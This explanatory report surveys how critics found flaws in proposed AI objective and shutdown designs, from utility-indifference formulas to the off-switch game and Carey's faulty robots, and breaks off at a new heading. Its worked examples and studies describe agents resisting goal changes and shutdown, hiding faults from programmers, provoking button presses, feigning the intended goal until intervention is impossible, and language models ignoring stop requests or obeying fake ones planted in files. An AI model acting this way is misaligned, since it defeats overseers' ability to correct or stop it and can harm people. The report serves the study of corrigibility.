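# How informal peer critique has found flaws in proposed AI objective designs

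## What an AI objective design claims, and what counts as a flaw in it

An objective design is a proposal for what an AI system should maximise, or for how people should judge and correct its behaviour, that comes with a claim that the resulting system would be safe. Such proposals are part of AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems act as people intend. A design may be a formula, a shutdown mechanism, or a procedure for supervising a system that knows more than its supervisors. Researchers have published these designs since at least the early 2010s, and other researchers have found flaws in many of them, often outside journals, in forum comments, notes on drafts, workshops, emails and prize contests. This report calls the person who puts forward a design the proposer and anyone who looks for a case in which it fails a critic, though sometimes they are the same person.

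### Utility functions and expected utility

A utility function assigns a number to each possible outcome. Actions rarely have certain results, so to evaluate an action, an agent multiplies each outcome's number by its probability if the agent takes that action, then adds up the products. The sum is the action's expected utility. An expected utility maximiser always picks the action with the highest expected utility.

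A delivery robot might have a utility function that counts the parcels it delivers in a day. On the main road, it delivers 90 for certain. On a shortcut, it delivers 100 with probability 0.8, but with probability 0.2 it meets roadworks and delivers only 40. The shortcut's expected utility is 0.8 × 100 + 0.2 × 40 = 88, so the robot takes the main road. If the robot forces a pedestrian off the pavement, the accident lowers its utility only to the extent that it delays deliveries, unless the designers thought to include pedestrians in the function.

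The standard reason for modelling an AI as a utility maximiser comes from economics, and Omohundro (2009) gave it in *AGI-08 Talk*. An agent that does not act as if it were maximising some utility function can lose resources and get nothing it values in return. For example, someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis will keep paying to travel between the three cities for ever. Omohundro expected that AI systems able to rewrite themselves would remove such inconsistencies, and so end up close to the economists' ideal of a utility maximiser.

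### Why a maximiser protects its goal

Suppose the engineers plan to replace the robot's rule, before the next shift, with one that counts letters. Under the new rule, the robot would still deliver perhaps 10 parcels a day incidentally. Interfering with the update would use up time in which it could deliver 5 parcels, and would have a 50% chance of success. The robot scores both options with its current rule. Accepting the update scores 10, while interfering scores 85 if it succeeds and 5 if it fails, for an average of 0.5 × 85 + 0.5 × 5 = 45. The robot therefore interferes, even though its rule has no term for survival or disobedience.

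Making the robot understand more would not help. *Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015) points out that an agent of this kind could know that its programmers had meant to give it a different goal, but this would not change how it scores the future. It could even have reason to act as if it had the intended goal until the programmers could no longer intervene.

Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, argued that agents with a wide range of final goals would try to preserve those goals, a tendency he called goal-content integrity. He also listed exceptions, such as an agent that changes its goals to make a promise credible to others, or because a rarely used part of its utility function takes too many resources to store. Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence*, tested the argument more formally. He imagined an agent whose desires are drawn at random from the space of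 all possible desires, and asked which choices rationality would make more likely than chance. He found a bias towards preserving desires, but none towards survival or acquiring resources, two other tendencies Bostrom had predicted. Even goal preservation has counterexamples. Suppose an agent's only goal is to press the left of two buttons as often as possible, and pressing either button switches its goal to pressing the other. Letting its goal change is then the best way to achieve it. The argument therefore establishes goal preservation as a default that a designer has to remove on purpose, rather than as a law.

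Soares and colleagues called the property they wanted instead "corrigibility". A corrigible agent tolerates or helps attempts to correct it. At a minimum, it lets its programmers alter it or turn it off, does not manipulate or deceive them, and repairs broken safety measures or at least reports them. It also stays correctable as it changes itself or builds other systems. This last condition is needed because subagents, the other agents an AI builds or sets running, may not share its restrictions. Soares and colleagues wanted an agent with no incentive to resist correction, rather than one that has the incentive but is blocked by a barrier. They note that if a toaster design burns the bread, the next step is not to add a refrigerating element. They then concentrated on a small version of the task, the shutdown problem, which is to design an agent that shuts down when someone presses a button,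 neither prevents nor causes the press, and is otherwise useful.

Today's language models only partly fit this picture. In *ShutdownMod*, Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026) inserted stop requests into recordings of AI agents at work and gave seven current models a way to check that each request was genuine. Over 63,000 trials, the models failed to comply in 0.8% of cases on one set of software tasks, 3.6% on command-line tasks and 1.4% in sessions recorded with real developers. Without this check, the failure rate of one model, Fable 5, on the command-line tasks rose from zero to 23%. In 12% to 26% of the non-compliant replies, depending on the task set, the model put finishing the task first, which resembles the robot's reasoning. But on the command-line tasks, the model more often (39%) called the request suspicious, and a model's stated reason is weak evidence of what caused its behaviour.

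Jaipersaud and Creager (2026), in *Characterizing When Language Models Take Harmful Actions to Protect Their Assigned Goals*, made Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct choose between losing an assigned goal and doing some harm to keep it. A pure maximiser of the goal would have ignored the harm, but the model's ratings of the goal's importance and the harm's severity together explained more than half the variation in its choices on conflicts not used for fitting.

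People still dispute whether the theory applies to such systems. *Why Corrigibility is Hard and Important*, a post that reprints arguments by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where most of the *Corrigibility* authors worked, drew a long exchange about this. One commenter objected that expected utility theory describes neither humans nor language models, and that a toy problem with the theory built in may be unsolvable for reasons that do not carry over to real machines. Another replied that these are the best theorems available about rational agents, and that nobody rejects Newton's predictions because his theory has flaws. A third answered that physicists know where Newton's theory fails, but nobody has a comparable rule for expected utility theory. The dispute affects how much a criticism proves. If a proposer claims that a maximiser with a certain utility function would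 be safe, one case in which that maximiser would act unsafely refutes the claim, but it may be only weak evidence about a machine that maximises nothing.

### Oversight protocols

Other designs leave the AI's utility function alone and specify how people are to judge its work. They address systems "whose behavior humans cannot directly check", in the words of the Alignment Journal. An AI might write a program too long for anyone to read, and a supervisor who rewards whatever looks right will reward convincing mistakes. These designs, called oversight protocols, set rules meant to prevent this. In debate, for example, two AIs argue for opposing answers and a weaker judge picks the winner. The safety claim is that, under the protocol's rules, honest and correct work does better than deceptive work.

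### Three kinds of flaw

Every AI objective design rests on a claim of the form "if these things hold, the system will behave in this way". *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) splits such a guarantee into three components: a world model, which describes how the system's actions affect its surroundings; a safety specification, which states which effects are acceptable; and a verifier, which supplies the proof that the system meets the specification in the world as modelled. Each component can fail while the others are sound. For example, a proof that a cleaning robot will never enter a nursery can be valid for the modelled world even if the world model is wrong.

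- **Error in the proof:** the conclusion does not follow from the stated assumptions. *The proof covers both doors and overlooks the hatch on its own floor plan.*
- **False assumption:** the conclusion follows, but an assumption would not hold in use. *The proof takes the doors to be locked at night, and the staff prop them open.*
- **Wrong target:** the guarantee holds, but it is not the guarantee anyone wanted. *The robot stays out, as proved, and sweeps broken glass under the nursery door.*

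The difference matters because each kind of flaw takes different knowledge to find and allows the proposer different replies. A reader can find an error in a proof by studying the paper alone, and once someone points out the bad step, there is usually little to argue about. Even specialists make such errors fairly often. *Critical perspectives on provable security*, a review of fifteen years of critical papers on cryptography, includes a table of major security claims whose proofs contained fallacies. The conclusion of a flawed proof may still be true, and the proposer can sometimes fix the proof.

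A critic who attacks an assumption has to know something about the world. Dalrymple and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that covers a million miles without a safety driver intervening. The record supports an estimate of the car's failure rate only while other traffic behaves as before, and human drivers may grow more aggressive around such cars once they are used to them. The proposer can answer that the assumption will hold, or nearly hold, and the argument can go on for years. An assumption that the proposer has marked as doubtful differs from a hidden one. For example, Soares and colleagues assumed that programmers could already write a utility function for safe shutdown, but said in a footnote that this was unrealistic.

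A wrong target is the hardest flaw to find by formal means, because the formal statement is itself in doubt. The critic must have a view of what people wanted. For example, "stops whenever a message tells it to" is a poor statement of what people want from an agent, because the message may be fake. Besides testing real stop requests, Biyani and colleagues hid fake ones in the files and query results that agents read during their tasks. The agents had no way to check the source. Gemini 3.1 Pro, among the models most obedient to real requests, halted for 26 of the 32 fakes.

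Critics usually expose a false assumption or a wrong target with a counterexample, which describes a situation where the design meets its own specification and still behaves badly.

### Why critics work from the description

Engineers normally find flaws by building a system and watching it fail, but most objective designs could not be tested this way when they were proposed. Soares and colleagues were writing about systems at or above human general intelligence, which they noted did not yet exist. They added that it is easy to program a simple agent to shut down at the press of a button. Problems arise only when an agent can consider disabling the shutdown code or persuading its programmers not to press the button. A simple agent's obedience is therefore almost no evidence that a more capable agent would obey. Many designs are also mathematical definitions rather than programs. For example,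 nobody knows how to compute a utility function over every possible future of the world.

More capable systems remove only some of the difficulty. MIRI's *Why Corrigibility is Hard and Important* compares the problem to choosing a national dictator by first making the candidate mock dictator of a town. The townspeople can still beat him up, so his good conduct there shows little about what he would do with an army. Similarly, an AI that developers can safely test is in a different position from one that could successfully resist them.

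Testing is also limited because it can reveal failures but cannot show that there are none. Dalrymple and colleagues recall that ChatGPT went through months of evaluation before release and that users got around its safeguards within a day. A capable system might also detect that it is being tested and behave well for that reason. Good results can be misleading for simpler reasons too. In the simulated workplaces that Jaipersaud and Creager built, for example, the model seldom took the harmful action mainly because most runs ended before it had either taken or refused it.

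A critic reasons from the written design, working out which action a proposed rule would score highest or how a dishonest player could win under a proposed protocol. This method needs no hardware and, unlike tests, can be applied to agents that do not exist yet. It depends heavily on the proposal being definite. A design too vague for any counterexample to apply makes no claim, so the Alignment Journal asks contributors for arguments "precise enough to be wrong".

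### Where the criticism happens

| Setting | Who takes part | What outsiders can read | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forum comments | Anyone on the open site; vetted members on the specialist one | The post, the replies and the votes | Nobody rules on the flaw; moderators and members control prominence |
| Circulated draft | People the proposer invites | The finished text, seldom the comments | The proposer |
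| Workshop | Those who attend | A later write-up, if anyone produces one | Nobody, unless the participants agree |
| Contest | Anyone who meets the entry rules | Whatever the organisers publish | Judges, under announced rules |
| Journal review | A few experts whom an editor picks | The accepted paper, often without the reviews | The editor |

Much of the public criticism has taken place on two linked websites, LessWrong and the Alignment Forum. Anyone can post on LessWrong. The same team launched the Alignment Forum in 2018, and its founders regarded readers' ratings as a form of peer review. The AI Alignment Forum's *How do I get started in AI Alignment research?*, a set of answers from 2021, says that between 50 and 100 members could post there without review. The AI Alignment Forum's *Note! This is how submissions work for non-members* explains that a non-member's comment goes into a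 queue, and that the administrators accept or reject it within three days, with at least a sentence of explanation if they reject it. The comment is already public on LessWrong by then, so an unknown critic can publish an objection at once, and the administrators control only whether specialists are likely to see it. How they choose members is less clear. Replying to a complaint in *The Alignment Forum should have more transparent membership*, the administrators compared members to curators and said they invite only people with a long record of good work.

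In *Why is so much discussion happening in private Google Docs*, a researcher reported that private drafts on AI safety often drew about ten times as many comments as a typical Alignment Forum post, some from people who hardly ever wrote in public. People who replied to the post liked being able to choose their best critics and make embarrassing mistakes in private. But many objections never reach the published version, because the proposer disagrees with them or has no room for them. Access is also limited. The researcher had got into a couple of important drafts only after hearing of them by accident, and worried that one foolish comment would end the invitations. When someone catches a flaw in a draft, there is no public record of it, so the documented cases over-represent designs whose flaws survived until publication.

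Workshops leave even less of a record. MIRI held several on the shutdown problem with mathematicians, including an International Mathematical Olympiad gold medallist, and by its own account nobody came up with a really good idea.

A journal adds an adjudicator, a person or procedure that decides whether a claimed flaw is real. When the Alignment Journal set out its plans, its organisers called feedback on forums "extremely uneven and illegible" and said that only the most popular work got deep expert attention there. They also criticised conventional journals as slow, costly and often unfamiliar with the field, and said that confidential review reduces an expert's work to a single bit of information, accept or reject. Their plan combines features of both. Researchers may nominate themselves to review a paper, the journal pays them, probably between $500 and $2,000, and one of them writes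 a public summary of an accepted paper's strengths and weaknesses. The discussion stays confidential by default, though authors whose paper the journal rejects may publish it.

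## Objectives learned from people: happiness rewards and assistance games

People find it hard to write down everything they value, so some proposed designs have an AI learn its objective by observing them. Critics of two such designs imagined that the AI had learned something false about people, and worked out what it would do next.

### Rewarding machines for human happiness

In *Super-intelligent Machines*, a column in *Computer Graphics*, Bill Hibbard (2001) wanted to protect people from machines far more intelligent than themselves. He distrusted laws like Isaac Asimov's fictional rules for robots, because laws are ambiguous and a superintelligent machine would be good at finding loopholes. He proposed giving machines emotions instead, above all a love of every human being. Engineers would first train fairly simple machines to recognise happiness and unhappiness in faces, voices and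 body language. They would then build the recogniser permanently into a more intelligent machine as its source of reward. This is a form of reinforcement learning, in which a system learns to repeat behaviour that earns reward. The machine would also learn to predict happiness, so that it could work for people's future happiness as well as their present mood.

Hibbard found one counterexample himself. A machine that maximised average happiness might cause the deaths of unhappy people, since this would raise the average. He therefore wanted the machine to care for people more like a mother who values each of her children and gives the most attention to the one who needs it most. He gave no formula for this and named no learning algorithm, which later made it hard for him and his critic to agree on what the design would do.

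Eliezer Yudkowsky, later a co-author of *Corrigibility*, criticized Hibbard's reward on the SL4 mailing list in May 2003. He wrote that a euphoria drug would satisfy it, and so would "quintillions of tiny little micromachined mannequins". He argued that the machine would appear to work until it had the power to replace people. Hibbard (2003) replied that an intelligent mind would build a model of the world in which happiness goes with family, food, freedom and friends. He gave the example of a baby, who starts by valuing warmth and milk and ends up loving its mother. He also wrote that he valued the sound of happiness in his wife's voice but had never been tempted to drug her or replace her with a doll and a tape recording.

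### The smiley-face exchange of 2006

Three years later Yudkowsky circulated a draft chapter for a book on global catastrophic risks and asked readers for corrections. In the draft, he quoted Hibbard's proposal and asked whether a machine built on it would tile the galaxy with tiny molecular smiley faces. He also told a story about a US Army neural network that was meant to detect camouflaged tanks but had learned to detect cloudy days.

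Hibbard (2006) complained within days that he had never proposed using networks like the Army's, and that any machine worth calling superintelligent would recognise human expressions better than people do. In his public answer, *Reply to AIRisk*, he called the objection contradictory because it assumed a machine clever enough to control a galaxy but too stupid to tell a smiley face from a human one. He also said that his ideas had changed. In a 2004 paper, he had replaced the permanent recogniser with one that keeps learning and is rewarded when people agree with its judgements.

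Yudkowsky (2006) answered that telling two things apart is different from classifying them as someone wants. He imagined a machine trained on three human smiles, marked as good, and a dozen pictures of dogs, cats, boats and a car, marked as bad. Once it is far more powerful, the machine meets things outside the training set, including galaxies, tiny factories and smiley faces. One rule that fits the training examples puts the smiley faces with the smiles, and another puts them with the dogs. The machine can distinguish a smiley face from a smile, but it cannot learn from the new pictures which rule its makers had in mind. More computing power would not help, since even a planet-sized network could have learned to detect clouds from the same photographs.

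Yudkowsky pointed out that people would have no chance to correct the mistake early on, because the machine could not yet manufacture trillions of smiley faces for them to mark as bad. Once it could, the reward from so many faces would far outweigh people's frowns. He thought the 2004 version had the same defect, because tiny speakers chirping approval could replace people's agreement.

Hibbard replied that people nearly always agree on what is human, and that a machine rewarded for agreeing with them would learn the same classification. This is a reasonable answer for cases that people get to judge, but a weaker one for cases that arise only after the machine can produce the signs of agreement itself. Yudkowsky had the better argument about whether intelligence alone settles the classification, though he had not shown that every form of reinforcement learning must fail.

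Hibbard asked Yudkowsky to show exactly that or to attack a stronger design, for which he listed six conditions. Among other things, the machine would recognise emotions as accurately as any person and keep relearning how to do so, count the dead as maximally unhappy, and give misery more weight than happiness. Yudkowsky declined, comparing the changes to rearranging deck chairs on the Titanic. He also complained that a proposer who names no algorithm can always say that the real one would not have the problem.

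The exchange also shows why so few early criticisms are on record. Yudkowsky said the book's editors had asked him to quote particular people, but most proposals of this kind existed only in conversations and emails. He thought it unfair to hold an email written in thirty minutes to the standard of a journal paper, so he looked for a published version and found Hibbard's. He offered to add a footnote linking to Hibbard's reply.

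### The error Hibbard conceded

In April 2012 Hibbard still thought that machines could learn what people value, and in the *Muehlhauser-Hibbard Dialogue on AGI* (2012) he called doubts on that point "overly pessimistic". In *The Error in My 2001 VisFiles Column*, published that September, he conceded a different flaw, which was that a machine rewarded for people's satisfaction would alter people to make them easier to satisfy. He said that his papers of 2001, 2004 and 2008 all contained this error. He credited the general point to Marcus Hutter's 2005 book on universal AI and a 2011 conference paper by Daniel Dewey. He still held that the smiley-face argument was wrong, but called it moot.

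The flaw Hibbard admitted is in the target itself, whereas Yudkowsky's smiley-face example concerns what the recogniser has learned. Hibbard's flaw remains even if the machine reads happiness perfectly, because people who have had the right brain surgery really are satisfied. It therefore also defeats the stronger design that he had challenged Yudkowsky to attack. To find this kind of flaw, a critic has to suppose that the machine has learned correctly and then look for the easiest way to raise the score. Yudkowsky had already given an example in 2003, when he mentioned a euphoria drug, but the emails of June 2006 were mostly about whether a machine could recognise a face.

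Hibbard had by then designed a replacement. In *Avoiding Unintended AI Behaviors*, a 2012 conference paper, he split the AI into two stages. The first learns a model of the world, including a model of every person in it, but takes no actions. The second acts, and scores each possible future by asking the modelled people, as they are now, to rate it from 0 to 1. Suppose the AI can either build a hospital, which people would rate at 0.7 both now and later, or operate on everyone's brain, which people would rate at 0.1 now but 1 afterwards. Under Hibbard's rule the AI builds the hospital. Under the more obvious rule, in which people rate a future as they would be in that future, it would operate. Hibbard also fixed the list of raters at the present population, so that the AI could gain nothing by creating people who are easy to please.

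The repair makes it important to keep the AI's model of people up to date, so that it doesn't govern them by outdated tastes. Hibbard had the AI relearn this model periodically. But in *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014), he noted that an agent might calculate that removing the updates would score higher under its present utility function. The delivery robot interfered with its new rule for the same reason. To address this problem, Hibbard proposed a further design in which the agent models itself.

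In 2019 Hibbard compared his 2012 paper with *Human Compatible*, a book by the Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell. Russell's principles, as Hibbard quotes them, are that a machine's only objective should be to satisfy human preferences, that it should start out uncertain what they are, and that it should learn about them from human behaviour. Hibbard took the similarity as vindication. He left open how people today would rate a future in which their values had changed. A different answer to the problem of updates, based on the machine's uncertainty about human preferences, was to give it its own reason to accept correction.

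### Why an uncertain robot lets people switch it off

Russell's group studies assistance games, in which a person and a robot share the goal of maximising the person's utility, but only the person knows what it is. The robot infers the person's goals from their behaviour, a method called inverse reinforcement learning. In *The Off-Switch Game* (2017), Dylan Hadfield-Menell, Anca Dragan, Pieter Abbeel and Russell used this set-up to argue that a robot could have an incentive to leave its off switch working.

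The robot is considering an action that would give the person utility U. Switching off gives 0. The robot does not know U and has only a probability for each value it might take. It has three options:

- It can act at once, which is worth the mean of U.
- It can switch itself off, which is worth 0.
- It can announce the action and let the person decide. A person who knows U and chooses well will allow the action when U is above 0 and press the switch when U is below 0. The result is then whichever is larger of U and 0, written max(U, 0), so this option is worth the mean of max(U, 0).

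Whatever U turns out to be, max(U, 0) is at least U and at least 0. The same must hold for the averages, so

mean of max(U, 0) ≥ max(mean of U, 0).

The right-hand side is the value of the better of the robot's first two options, so letting the person decide is never worse than either. It is strictly better whenever U could turn out either positive or negative.

Suppose a gardening robot is deciding whether to cut down an old tree. It estimates a 60% chance that the owner wants more light and a 40% chance that the owner loves the tree.

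| What the owner wants | Probability | Fell the tree | Switch off | Ask first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More light | 0.6 | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| To keep the tree | 0.4 | −8 | 0 | 0 |
| Mean | | 2.8 | 0 | 6 |

Asking is worth 3.2 more than felling the tree at once, because the owner's veto prevents an expected harm of 3.2 (0.4 × 8). The robot leaves the switch alone because the owner knows something it doesn't, and it has no rule telling it to obey.

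This incentive shrinks as the robot becomes more confident. If it is 99% sure that the owner wants light, asking is worth 9.9 and acting 9.82, so asking gains only 0.08. If it is certain, asking gains nothing. The derivation also assumes that the owner never makes a mistake. If the owner gives the wrong answer 5% of the time, the robot that is 60% sure still does much better by asking, which is worth 5.54, than by acting, which is worth 2.8. But for the robot that is 99% sure, asking is now worth about 9.40, less than the 9.82 it expects from felling the tree, so it goes ahead without permission. That might be reasonable if its 99% confidence were well founded, but the calculation gives no protection if that confidence is mistaken.

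### Carey's faulty robots

*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Ryan Carey, 2017) took up that case. CIRL, or cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, is the original name for the assistance game. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute supported the work, and Nate Soares, first author on *Corrigibility*, commented on drafts. Carey argued that people need an off switch most when the robot's programming has gone wrong, so the robot ought to respect the switch even then.

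Carey adapted a model by Smitha Milli and colleagues in which the person recommends an action at every step and the robot decides whether to follow it. The robot knows the person's reward function except for one number, θ, which it must infer from the recommendations. Carey let the robot's copy of the reward function be wrong and added a shutdown action that is available only in certain situations, which he called button states.

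In his games, θ is 0 or 1 with equal probability. The robot can take a safe path worth 1 to the person, or a risky path worth 2 − 52θ, which is 2 if θ is 0 and −50 if θ is 1. The robot has the right formula in 90% of cases. In the other 10%, a programmer has made a sign error, so the robot calculates the risky path's value as 2 + 52θ, which gives 2 or 54. The robot does not account for the possibility that its formula is wrong.

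With no off switch, the faulty robot takes the risky path whatever the person recommends, since both 2 and 54 are more than 1. In one game out of twenty, the robot is faulty and θ is 1, so the person loses 50, which lowers the average result by 2.5. The other nineteen games can bring in at most 2 each, adding at most 1.9 to the average, so the person does worse than if the robot had never been switched on.

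Carey then added the switch. The faulty robot ignores it, and the off-switch derivation shows why. The robot believes that U is either 2 or 54. Both are above 0, so max(U, 0) always equals U and the person's veto has no value. The robot also assumes that people occasionally choose at random, in fewer than 1% of cases, so it can treat an order to shut down as a mistake. It is still unsure about θ, but that uncertainty gives it no reason to stop.

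| Version of the game | What the faulty robot does | Best average result for the person |
|---|---|---|
| No off switch | Takes the risky path | Below 0 |
| Switch that the robot may ignore | Ignores the order | Below 0 |
| Obedience to the switch hard-coded | Shuts down when told to | 0.9 |
| Hard-coded, but the robot can avoid the button state | Goes round it | Below 0 |
| As above, with a large reward for shutting down | Shuts down, as a sound robot also does | 0 |

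Hard-coding works in the third game because the person can recommend the safe path and then order a shutdown. A sound robot takes the safe path and earns 1, while a faulty one reaches the button state and stops there, earning 0. In the fourth game, the robot takes another route to the risky outcome because a person at the button might press the button. In the conference version of the paper, Carey (2018) set the compensating reward in the last game at 100, and even robots with the right formula then shut down instead of working. Utility indifference, which gives the robot a reward for shutting down equal to what it would have expected from carrying on, succeeded when avoiding the button reduced the robot's reward by 0.01 and failed when avoiding it increased the reward by 0.01.

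A wrong prior (the probabilities the robot starts with) can do the same damage as a wrong formula. Suppose the gardening robot assumes that its owner gives the wrong order 1% of the time, with each mistake independent of the others, and that the chance the owner wants to keep the tree is one in a million. Each order to stop makes the odds that the owner wants to keep it 99 times higher. After three orders the robot puts the chance at about 49%, so it still expects to gain by felling the tree, and it stops only after the fourth. If it starts with a probability of exactly zero, no number of orders will change that, because zero multiplied by 99 is still zero.

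Milli and colleagues had suggested a safeguard against such mistakes. The robot obeys for a trial period, checks how well its model predicts the person's orders, and defers permanently if the model predicts badly. Carey also found a counterexample to this safeguard, in which a robot cannot distinguish a good action from a bad one and does the bad one whenever it means to do either. The robot sees the person order what looks like the same action every time, so it predicts the orders perfectly. It passes its own test, concludes that it understands the person, and does the bad action from then on. If the good action was shutting down, the robot has learned to ignore the off switch.

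Carey's games do not contradict the theorem of Hadfield-Menell and colleagues. He accepted that it holds if the robot's beliefs about the person are correct given the evidence, but objected that a safety device should not depend on this. In the terms used earlier, the flaw he found is a false assumption. His games show that the failure is possible, but not how common it would be, since he chose the 10% error rate and the loss of 50 himself. He wanted a shutdown module small and simple enough for engineers to verify. He also wanted it to work even when the rest of the program is badly wrong, and the robot to have some incentive to keep it. He thought such a system could probably be described within the assistance-game framework, but he did not build one.

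### Fully updated deference

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute raised a related objection that applies even without a programming error. An uncertain robot defers to people because it can learn from them. Once it has learned everything it can, it has no reason to defer, and if what it has learned is still wrong, nobody can stop it. The institute calls this the problem of fully updated deference.

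The Astral Codex Ten blog post *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) explains it with a robot that thinks people want either red paperclips or yellow staples. If it guesses, it has a 50% chance of being right. If letting people switch it off and carry on by themselves would achieve 60% of what it wants, shutdown beats guessing, as the off-switch game predicts. But the robot could also refuse to shut down, study people until it knows which they prefer, and then make that. By its own standard, this would achieve nearly 100%. If people actually want neither, the robot's uncertainty about which of the two they prefer does not protect them.

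The blog published short replies from Russell, with Yudkowsky's answers. Russell thought the objection misread the proposal. A robot could become certain of such a bad goal only if its designers had given every other goal a probability of zero. With a sensible prior, it would act cautiously, ask permission and keep learning. Even "keep observing" is an action people might object to, for example if the robot is blocking a railway line, so the robot would have reason to let them veto that too. Russell added that a robot whose final goal was slightly off would probably still serve people far better than their own efforts if it gave them 99.9% of the utility they could have had.

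Yudkowsky replied that a robot stops learning when gathering more evidence is no longer worthwhile, which can happen well before it is certain. It can also predict that moment and protect itself in advance. He expected any learning rule that people now know how to state to settle on a goal far from what people value. A robot with a perfect rule would be safe to leave running, but it would still not let anyone switch it off.

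The blog's author did not take a side and said the disagreement was about whether the robot could end up with a wrong model of people that no evidence would correct. Carey's games are directly relevant to this question. Russell's remedy, which he also gives in *Human Compatible*, is to give every logically possible preference some probability. That would fix the gardening robot with the zero prior, but not a robot with a sign error in the formula that connects preferences to rewards, because the error can make the robot draw the wrong conclusion from good evidence. Carey also doubted that any real machine could reason over every possible value function, and expected engineers to use approximations, each of which could leave something out. With his figure of 99.9%, Russell assumes that the outcome is nearly right, but a goal that agrees with people's in almost every ordinary situation can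 still lead to something terrible when a powerful machine maximizes it.

The two sides also wanted different guarantees. Russell's group offers a robot that defers when it can learn something by deferring, whereas Soares and colleagues had asked for one that developers can stop even when it sees no reason to stop. By the latter standard, the off-switch game has the wrong target, and improving the prior reduces the risk but doesn't guarantee that developers can stop the robot.

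### Assistance games after the exchange

Russell and his collaborators have since found another limit of the original game, which assumes that the person knows at least as much as the robot about what the action will do. In *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024), Andrew Garber, Rohan Subramani, Russell and colleagues dropped this assumption and proved that a robot which shares a perfectly rational person's goals may still do best by avoiding shutdown. The gardening robot might have seen that the tree's roots are about to break a gas pipe, but have no way to tell the owner, who would veto the felling. Acting without asking is then better for both of them. The researchers also found that allowing limited communication can make the robot defer less often.

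Other work has tested whether such a system can be built with modern methods. In the 2022 exchange, the blog's argument was that neural network training has no natural place for goal uncertainty, and Russell answered that future systems might combine networks with more programmable parts. Cassidy Laidlaw, Eli Bronstein and colleagues, again including Russell, built a system that combines the two in *AssistanceZero* (2025). Their assistant helps a person construct buildings in the video game Minecraft without being told which of more than 10^400 possible goals the person has. A neural network predicts the person's actions and the rewards, and a search procedure uses these predictions to plan. The assistant did better than systems trained by imitation or ordinary reinforcement learning, and human players needed fewer actions to finish their buildings with its help. This is good evidence that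 the method can work at a scale well beyond the toy games of 2017. But every goal is an arrangement of blocks in a world whose rules the programmers know completely, so the experiment does not test what happens when the person wants something the designers did not include.

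## Utility functions for a shutdown button

Soares and colleagues tried to write a utility function for an agent that accepts shutdown even when it sees no reason to stop. They tested each candidate function by writing down a decision problem with very few options and calculating which one the agent would choose. The method takes about a page of arithmetic, and every function they examined failed the test.

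### Five requirements in a three-step world

In the model that Soares and colleagues used, the agent takes one action, the programmers then press the shutdown button or leave it alone, and the agent sees which and takes a second action. The programmers have supplied two utility functions. The normal one, U_N, is their first attempt at stating their goals and may be wrong. The shutdown one, U_S, rewards shutting down safely. The task is to combine the two into a single function U that meets five requirements:

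1. The agent shuts down if someone presses the button.
2. It has no incentive to prevent a press.
3. It has no incentive to press the button itself or to cause a press.
4. It builds subagents and successors only if they obey shutdown commands too.
5. Otherwise, it maximises U_N.

They rejected simply adding penalties for deceiving people or blocking the button. An agent that still gains by misleading its programmers would look for ways to influence them that are not covered by the penalty's definition of deception.

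### Why joining the two functions fails

The simplest combination sets U equal to U_N if nobody presses the button and to U_S if somebody does. An agent with only U_S will shut down whether doing so is worth 1 or 1,000, so the scale of U_S doesn't matter. It matters once the functions are combined, because the agent then compares the utility of shutting down with the utility it can get by working.

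Suppose the delivery robot expects to deliver 90 parcels today. It has a fault, and there is a 30% chance that the programmers will notice it and press the button. The robot can give up 5 parcels' worth of time either to hide the fault, which lowers the chance of a press to 10%, or to drive erratically, which raises it to 90%.

| Payoff for shutting down | Work normally | Hide the fault | Drive erratically |
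|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 78 | 81.5 | 53.5 |
| 90 | 90 | 85.5 | 89.5 |
| 150 | 108 | 91.5 | 143.5 |

With a shutdown payoff of 50, the robot hides the fault, since 0.9 × 85 + 0.1 × 50 = 81.5 is more than 0.7 × 90 + 0.3 × 50 = 78. With a payoff of 150, it drives erratically to make a press more likely. Soares and colleagues proved that an agent will take any wasteful action that makes a press less likely if the shutdown payoff is low enough, and any wasteful action that makes a press more likely if the payoff is high enough. In this example, the robot hides the fault when the payoff is below 67.5 and drives erratically when it is above about 90.8. If each of these actions lost only one parcel, the safe range would shrink to between 85.5 and about 90.2. Setting the payoff too high may be more dangerous than setting it too low, because an agent that cannot reach its own button might deliberately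 do harm to make people press it.

A payoff of 90 works because it equals what the robot expects to earn anyway, but that expectation changes during the day. If a road closes and the robot can deliver only 40 parcels, 90 is far too high, and if a large order raises the figure to 140, 90 is too low. The payoff therefore has to change with the robot's expected earnings.

### Armstrong's indifference

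Five years before *Corrigibility*, its co-author Stuart Armstrong worked out a way to make an AI indifferent to being shut down, while at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. *Utility indifference* (Armstrong, 2010) imagines an AI whose motives nobody fully understands and a person ready to set off explosives that would destroy it. An AI that meant to turn against people would normally seize the explosives first. If it valued being blown up exactly as much as succeeding, it would probably skip that step, because a simpler plan has fewer ways to fail, and the person could still set off the explosives.

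The designer can make this change without understanding the AI's utility function. The designer picks a random event with two outcomes, such as a quantum measurement, and connects one outcome to the detonator. For each possible history of the world up to that event, a correction adds a constant to the utility of the worlds with the explosion, so that the average utility is the same after either outcome. Armstrong proved that the AI's decisions before the event then no longer depend on how probable the explosion is.

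Soares, Fallenstein, Yudkowsky and Armstrong adapted this to the button. Their U equals U_N if nobody presses and U_S + f(a) if somebody does, where a is the agent's first action and

f(a) = E[U_N | no press; a] − E[U_S | press; a].

The first term is the average normal utility the agent expects after action a, counting only the cases in which nobody presses the button. It compensates the agent for what it loses by shutting down. The second term takes away whatever the agent expects to get from shutting down. If somebody presses, the agent expects E[U_S | press; a] + f(a), which comes to E[U_N | no press; a]. It expects the same amount if nobody presses, so the chance of a press drops out of the calculation:

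expected U of action a = E[U_N | no press; a].

Working normally is now worth 90 to the delivery robot and either trick is worth 85, whatever the chance of a press. The robot would not give up any deliveries to change that chance. After a press, f(a) is a fixed amount that the second action cannot change, so the robot maximizes U_S by shutting down. The formula meets the first requirement and, on a strict reading, the fifth. It also appears to meet the second and third.

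### Managing the news

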